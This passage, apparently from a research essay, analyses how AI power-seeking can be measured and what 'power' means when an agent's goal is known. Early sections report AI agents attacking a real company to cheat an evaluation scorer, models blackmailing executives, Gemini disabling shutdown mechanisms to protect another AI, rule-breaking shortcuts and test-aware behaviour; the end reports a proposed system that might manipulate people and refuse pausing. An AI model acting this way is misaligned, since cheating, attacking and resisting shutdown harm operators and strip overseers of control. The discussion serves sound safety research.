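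Knowing the motive in advance might not have been enough to predict the attack. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, and that the agents could have passed by cheating in a way they had already found. An observer who knew the agents' motive and the real scoring rules would have expected them to cheat that way and stop. The observer also needed to know about the agents' mistaken belief.

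Wanting to pass doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, either. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. They may have expected to benefit in return, or treated the group's success as part of their goal.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but there was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to review it, and they describe these as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. Their account is still much better evidence about motive than the attack alone, which would look the same whether the agents wanted answers, information about scoring or control of computers for later use.

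### Role-play and the recognition of tests

A common objection to these experiments is that the prompt tells the model what role to play, so a model that blackmails an executive might just be continuing the story it was given. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming to twentieth-century attempts to teach apes language. It points out that current models do nothing until someone prompts them, and that experimenters often assign a goal, sometimes to be achieved "at all costs", and then call the model a schemer for pursuing it.

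A Google DeepMind team found that scheming and self-preserving sabotage dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't emphasise the goal, and said that businesses almost never write prompts with such emphasis (Fortune, 2026). However, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models protected other AI systems from shutdown even without it. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when its past interactions with the other system had been positive.

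That result is a problem for anyone who predicts a model's behavior from its stated goal, because the assigned work didn't include protecting another system. It doesn't refute the role-play objection, though, since a history of friendly interactions may suggest a story about loyalty. *Instrumental Choices* is stronger evidence against that objection. Its tasks were mundane and its prompts didn't mention the shortcuts, but models still took them, mainly when they were useful.

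A model that role-plays a ruthless agent while it has access to real systems can do real damage. Role-play therefore doesn't make the behaviour harmless, but it may still make the experiments poor evidence about the model's goals.

A further problem is that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour in either direction. Google DeepMind found that 33% of the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once included text questioning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% among the smaller number of such runs where the user had told Gemini in advance to allow shutdown. Gemini's goal may have been to finish the maths, to follow the priority instruction, or to solve the puzzle it thought the tester had set.

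In other tests, models may behave better when they suspect they're being tested. One Gemini model in *Instrumental Choices* reasoned that if it broke the rules, "I'd fail an alignment test". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those the model didn't take the shortcut. So few cases can't explain much of the overall result, unless many models recognised the test without writing it down, which the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out. Recognising an evaluation doesn't make a model harmless. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' interest in the evaluation led them to attack a real company.

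### Measuring the effect of knowing the goal

These experiments changed the model's instructions, its circumstances or the means available to it, and then counted how often it misbehaved. None of them varied what an observer knew. To measure how much knowing the goal improves predictions, researchers would need two groups of forecasters who see the same environment and predict the same runs, with only one group told the goal.

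Experimenters would also need to randomly assign the model many different goals in that environment. Extra resources or continued operation should help with some goals but not with others, such as shutting down promptly. If staying on helps with every goal, forecasters can predict that the model will stay on even if they don't know its goal.

For forecasters who know the true rate of power-seeking under each goal, learning the goal reduces their average squared error by the variance in that rate across goals. For example, if half of the goals lead to power-seeking in 30% of runs and half in 5%, someone who doesn't know the goal should predict 17.5%, with an average squared error of about 0.144. Someone who knows the goal has an average error of about 0.129. If the rate were 17.5% under every goal, knowing the goal wouldn't reduce the error.

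*Instrumental Choices* gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Three of its seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts. Knowing whether a run used one of those three tasks would reduce the squared error by about 4%, while knowing whether the model was a Gemini would reduce it by about 7%. Both figures are probably too high, because the groups were chosen after seeing the results. The tasks also differed in their tools, rules and shortcuts as well as their objectives, so the 4% doesn't measure the goal's effect alone.

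An experiment would have to keep those other features fixed, along with the model's permissions and what it believes about its situation. It would also have to check that the model has the goal it was assigned. One way is to compare goals written into prompts with goals instilled by training, and then test each model on choices where the intended goal and its most likely substitutes would lead to different actions. Without that check, if forecasters who learned the assigned goal did badly, researchers couldn't tell whether knowing an agent's goal is of little use or the forecasters had learned the wrong goal.

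## What power can mean once the goal is certain

Once an observer is certain of an agent's goal, POWER measures only success at that goal, and it can be at its highest for a machine that is switched off. Someone who calls that machine powerless is using the word in a different sense, and it has several that survive when nobody doubts what the agent wants:

- success, or how fully the agent can get what it actually wants
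- the range of outcomes the agent could bring about, whether it wants them or not
- causal influence, or how much the agent's actions affect what happens next
- control over other agents, or the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't

The fork example separates the first three. The last row of the table uses a measure called empowerment, defined below.

| | Start | Hub | After shutdown |
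|---|---|---|---|
| Success, if the agent wants only shutdown | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Success, if the agent wants only A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lasting outcomes within reach | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Causal influence over two steps, in bits | 2 | 1.58 | 0 |

Only the success figures change with the goal, and only they help predict what the agent will do. An agent that wants shutdown will shut down at once, even though going to the hub would leave it with more possible outcomes and more influence. The fork contains no other agents, so it can't illustrate control over them.

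### The contented slave

Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, defines power as the ability to force an outcome and success as getting what one wants. He notes that a slave whose preferences always match his master's will always succeed but may have no power.

Philosophers use a similar figure, the contented slave associated with Isaiah Berlin, to criticise the definition of freedom as not being stopped from doing what you want. Under that definition, a slave can become free by giving up the wish to leave, and a tyrant can liberate his subjects by training them to want less. Carter and Huseynli (2026) point out in *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty* that Berlin found something like this idea in Epictetus, St Ambrose and Kant, though he connected it more with the independence of a wise person than with extinguishing desires.

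Berlin (1958) avoids the problem in *Two Concepts of Liberty* by asking what a person could do if other people didn't interfere. On this view, blocking all but one of a person's options wrongs them, even if the remaining option is excellent.

Once it has shut down, the agent that wants only shutdown is in much the same position as the contented slave, because its one remaining option is the one it wants. At the hub, it has three options and wants none of them. If it could change its goal there to valuing A, its success would rise from 0 to 1 without any new options. However, the slave's wants changed to fit his situation, whereas the agent had the same goal throughout and closed off its other options itself. This difference in history doesn't affect a measure of success, though it may matter a great deal to whether we call someone free.

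An agent can also succeed by luck. If it wants to be switched off and an operator was about to do that anyway, it gets what it wants without doing anything. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies how an AI's advice can reduce a person's control, objects to POWER on these grounds, because a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER even though the agent isn't controlling anything.

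### Three voters

Voting is the clearest numerical example. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol decide a yes-or-no question by majority. Ann and Ben's votes can combine in four ways, and Carol's vote settles the result in the two where they disagree. Her vote is therefore decisive in half of the combinations, and the same is true for Ann and Ben. Political scientists call this fraction the absolute Banzhaf index.

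Carol gets her way more often than she decides. If all three vote as if by tossing a coin, she wins whenever Ann and Ben split and half of the time when they agree, which makes 3/4. Both figures change once we know how the others vote:

| How they vote | Carol is decisive | Carol gets her way |
|---|---|---|
| All three independently | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Ann and Ben always agree, Carol votes independently | 0 | 1/2 |
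| All three always agree | 0 | 1 |
| Ann and Ben always disagree | 1 | 1 |

When all three always agree, Carol is in the position of Braham's slave. She always gets her way and never makes a difference.

Ann's power also depends on why she and Ben agree. If Ben copies Ann, she decides every vote, because changing her mind changes two votes. If they happen to think alike, Ann's vote decides the outcome only when Carol opposes them, which is half the time. The voting record would look the same in both cases, so to judge Ann's power, an observer needs to know what Ben would do if she voted differently.

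### Whether a person's preferences affect their power

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argue that a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's preferences. They follow the philosopher Peter Morriss in treating power as a generic ability, a capacity to affect outcomes which a person has whether or not they use it. This ability depends on what they call the game form, which consists of the players, their strategies and the outcomes these lead to. Adding preferences turns the game form into a game, from which we can work out how people will use their power.

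Their main reason is that not wanting to do something is different from being unable to do it. They imagine Robinson Crusoe on his island with a computer that lets him read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He hates Wagner, so he always reads, but he could still watch the opera. They also warn against confusing having an ability with using it. Salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and the US Congress has the power to override a presidential veto even if no president ever vetoes anything.

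The dispute grew out of cases like one in which a national government needs the consent of at least one of two provinces to pass a law. The Banzhaf index assigns a power of 3/4 to the government and 1/4 to each province. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén had argued that the provinces have practically no power, because the government can offer one of them almost nothing and a rational province will accept rather than be left out. Braham and Holler answer that the province is able to refuse but doesn't want to.

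That seems right, because an agent known to want only A is still able to choose B from the hub, even though it never will. This ability doesn't help predict the agent's behaviour while the goal really is certain. It matters if the observer turns out to be wrong about the goal, or if somebody retrains the agent or takes over its controls.

Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that a player's preferences affect the player's options as well as the choice among them, because people respond to what they think the player wants. Their example is the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, whose oil money bought more or less depending on what other governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and engineering parts.

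The same could happen in the fork. Suppose an operator dislikes A and can block it. If the operator learns that the agent wants A, they will block it, and the agent will have two outcomes at the hub instead of three. If the agent wants B, the operator may not bother to block A. Certainty about the goal can therefore change the agent's options when it is held by someone who can intervene, but not when it is held by an outside observer.

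Napel and Widgrén also object to how Braham and Holler treat phobias. If someone is so afraid of lifts that they could never choose to take one, Braham and Holler would remove the lift from that person's options, but keep it for someone who merely prefers the stairs. Napel and Widgrén answer that strong dislike and phobia differ only in degree, so the line is arbitrary. This is a fair point about people, and it applies at least as well to an AI model trained to refuse certain requests. One could test this by changing the model's instructions or incentives, and if any change gets it to comply, it was able to comply all along.

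The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Napel and Widgrén agree that power concerns potential outcomes, not the utility a player attaches to them. In a footnote, Braham and Holler set aside the question of how other people's preferences should affect the measure. Carol's figure of zero comes entirely from Ann's and Ben's preferences, so Braham and Holler's argument doesn't rule it out.

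Morriss distinguishes ability, which is what someone could do in suitable circumstances, from ableness, which is what they can do in their actual circumstances. The political scientist Keith Dowding considers this distinction important for measuring what people can do. Carol has the ability to decide a vote, but she lacks the ableness while Ann and Ben agree.

One could satisfy both sides by working out how others will respond to what they believe about the agent, then listing the outcomes the agent could bring about, regardless of how much it likes them. Napel and Widgrén consider a similar approach, but caution that the agent could reach some of these outcomes only through a surprise move, which others would have prevented had they expected it. That may be a good reason to exclude such outcomes when studying parliaments, but they are the ones to worry about when supervising an AI system.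 A system that people trust because they think it only wants to shut down may have more of these outcomes available than a system nobody trusts.

### Success compared with a bystander's

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, defend a measure based on success. They ask why anyone should care what a player can do if it would never be rational to do it. To remove the effect of luck, they compare a player's average success with that of a dummy player who has no say. In the three-person vote, a dummy gets their preferred result 1/2 of the time and a real voter 3/4, so having a vote adds 1/4.

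They show why preferences matter with an example in which three legislators vote in turn on raising their own pay. All of them want the raise, but each would rather be seen voting against it. If the raise passes, a legislator who voted against it gets 2 and one who voted for it gets 1. If it fails, they get 0 and −1 respectively. The first legislator votes against, knowing that the other two will then have to vote for it, and gets 2 while they get 1. Counting decisive votes would still give all three the same power.

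Braham and Holler could reply that the voting order is part of the game form, so a good enough preference-free measure would include it. But the order helps the first legislator only because of what all three want. If they cared about the money but not how they voted, going first wouldn't help.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg's measure averages over many possible preferences, but a known goal leaves only one. Only the comparison with a dummy can then separate power from luck. When Ann, Ben and Carol always agree, a dummy who shares their views also succeeds every time, so Carol's vote adds nothing to her success. Likewise, an agent that wants to be shut down gains nothing from its own switch if the operator is about to press another one.

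They also argue that the right definition of power depends on the question. Defining power as success is useful for predicting what an agent with a known goal will do, because an optimal agent does whatever makes it most successful. I would use ability when deciding which tools to give the agent, since we may be wrong about its goal.

### Counting the options

The simplest way to measure ability is to count. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu derived this from three conditions on how much freedom a set of options gives:

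- Any two sets with a single option give the same freedom.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank.

The single options x and y tie, so adding z to each gives two pairs, {x, z} and {y, z}, that also tie. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size tie and that larger sets always rank higher. The hub in the fork therefore gives more freedom than shutdown under this ranking, whatever the agent wants.

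The usual objection, pressed by Amartya Sen, is that the ranking ignores how good the options are. Under this ranking, three terrible options give as much freedom as three excellent ones, and four terrible options give more. The ranking also ignores how similar the options are. A blue car adds little for someone who can travel only by red car, but it gives a real alternative to someone who can travel only by train. The condition about adding the same option to both sets requires treating these gains as equal. Thorstad's Dreamland, with 27 nearly identical dream states, would therefore easily outrank the hub.

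Knowing the agent's goal doesn't solve this. The goal puts a value on every option, but an agent that can choose freely gets only its best option, so valuing a set of options by the agent's own goal just measures success again. For the agent that wants only shutdown, any set that includes shutdown is worth 1 and any other set is worth 0.

In 1998, Pattanaik and Xu explored a compromise that counts only the options some reasonable person might like best. This brings preferences back into the measure, though they needn't be the agent's own. POWER can be used in a similar way if an observer who knows the agent's goal still calculates it over a broad distribution of goals. The hub then still scores 3/4 and shutdown 1/2, but these scores now measure how well someone with an unspecified goal could do from that position, rather than expressing a belief about the agent. That is worth knowing before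 connecting an AI system to a bank or a power grid, since somebody might steal or retrain the system. People can dispute the choice of this distribution just as they could dispute the choice of prior.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that needs no goals at all. They called it empowerment. Imagine that an agent can send a message to its future self only through its actions, and that its future self can read the message only from what it then observes. Empowerment is the most information that such a message could carry. For actions A over T steps and the resulting state S, it is:

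Empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions.

Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which reliably takes it to a different room. Its future self can tell from the room which button it pressed, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If each button leads to the wrong room 10% of the time, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If both buttons pick a room at random, it is 0. The agent can still end up in either room, but it can't influence which. Empowerment therefore distinguishes control from chance, which a list of possible outcomes doesn't. When every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

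Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for needing an arbitrary time horizon, in a comparison that also appears in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the fork, for example, moving from the start to the hub raises empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 if the horizon is one step, but lowers it from 2 bits to 1.58 if the horizon is two. POWER uses the agent's discount rate instead of a cutoff.

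Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment can miss how present choices affect later ones. In the earlier pair of environments, an agent can stay put or visit one other state, and in one environment it has to come straight back. At any fixed horizon the agent can end up in either of the two states, so its empowerment is exactly 1 bit in both environments, although a patient agent has less POWER where it has to come back. The difference is larger if we know that the agent wants only to be in the other state, because it can be there all of the time in one environment but only half of the time where it has to come back. They suggest that measuring information about the agent's whole path, instead of its final state, might fix this problem.

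*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* favors empowerment as a measure in two respects. It needs no prior over goals, and it measures how well someone can steer outcomes rather than how lucky they are. But the paper objects that empowerment doesn't depend on what a person values, so a fall in empowerment doesn't show how much they have lost by their own standards.

### Control over other agents

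Braham quotes the philosopher Stanley Benn's definition, by which A has power over B if A gets B to do something that B was reluctant to do and wouldn't have done if A hadn't wanted it. By this definition, Ann has no power over Ben if he copies her gladly, even though she decides every vote. Braham and Holler point out that power over someone implies an ability to affect outcomes, but that a person can have such an ability, like being able to throw a rock 20 metres, without having power over anybody.

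Whether an agent could overcome people's resistance depends on the people's goals and not on its own, because people resist only what they don't want. Whether it would try depends on both their goals and its own. For example, an agent that wants only to be switched off has no reason to seek control over people who leave the switch within its reach.

But suppose an operator restarts the agent every morning, so that it is off only half of the time. Accepting this is worth 0.5 to the agent. If it could try to disable the operator and stay off for good, and failure meant staying on forever, trying would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 50%, assuming it had no other drawbacks. The prediction changed because the operator's behaviour changed, even though the agent's goal is the same as before and just as certain.

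### Helping people without knowing their goals

The distinction between success and options also matters for machines meant to help people. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares assistants that work out what a person wants with assistants that try to increase the person's empowerment.

Du and colleagues' main comparison used a simulated person on a grid, trapped by blocks too heavy for the person to move. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. One assistant kept a list of candidate goals and updated the probability of each after every move the person made. The other ignored goals and moved blocks to increase the number of states that the person and the blocks could end up in. They ran 100 trials of each version and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

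| Assistant | Trapped in a corner: success (steps) | Trapped in the centre: success (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it from every space on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

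Inferring the person's goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and included the true one, because the person reached the goal sooner. With a long list, or one that left out the true goal, inference often failed. The assistant would put a block on the true goal, and the person would wait beside it. Because the person had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more, and both stayed stuck. An assistant designed to increase the person's options would have moved the block.

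The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes inference look better than it is. Consider a case where the person is trapped in the centre and the assistant assigns probability p to the true goal being one of its two candidates. If each failure counts as the full 1,000 steps, inference is faster on average only when p is above 99.5%. If each failure counts as 20 steps, the threshold is about 73%. So an assistant can be fairly sure of someone's goal and still do better by ignoring it, if a mistake would be serious and hard to undo.

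Du and colleagues also tested a simplified measure with real people steering a simulated lunar lander and found that it raised their success rate. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, which helps a pilot land almost anywhere.

In some tasks, having more options rarely hurts. But someone who asks a friend to hide the biscuits wants fewer options, and an assistant designed to maximize people's options would put the biscuits back on the table. If the assistant knows the person wants fewer options, it has no good reason to prefer that they have more.

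Heitzig and Potham (2025) apply the idea to highly capable AI systems in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They propose that such systems should manage human power, measured over a wide variety of possible human goals, instead of maximising an ordinary reward. Based on simple model situations and a grid-world experiment, they think this might be safer and still very beneficial. They say tests in large environments with real people are crucially needed, and they worry that the system could learn a convenient but false model of how people behave.

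A related proposal, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), explains why the system shouldn't always take the highest-scoring action. The proposed measure of human power will almost certainly miss some aspects of it, and a system that maximised the score might sacrifice those aspects. The system therefore picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to 2 raised to the power βQ, where Q is an action's score in bits and β sets how strongly the system favours higher scores. If one action scores a bit higher than another, the system is twice as likely to take it when β is 1 and 1,024 times as likely when β is 10. A low β gives more protection against errors in the measure, but it also makes the system more likely to take actions that reduce human power as measured.

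The designers would have written this objective down, so an observer could know it exactly, but the observer would still have to expect some familiar behaviour. Heitzig and Potham report that their system might manipulate people's beliefs, widen the gap in power between individual people and AI systems, and sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. They aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase total human power.

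I find that hard to accept in the case of pausing. Berlin observed that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of freedom, and that how much a government interferes with people is a separate question from who governs them. A system that refused to be paused so that it could preserve people's options might leave them a great many, but not the option of stopping it.
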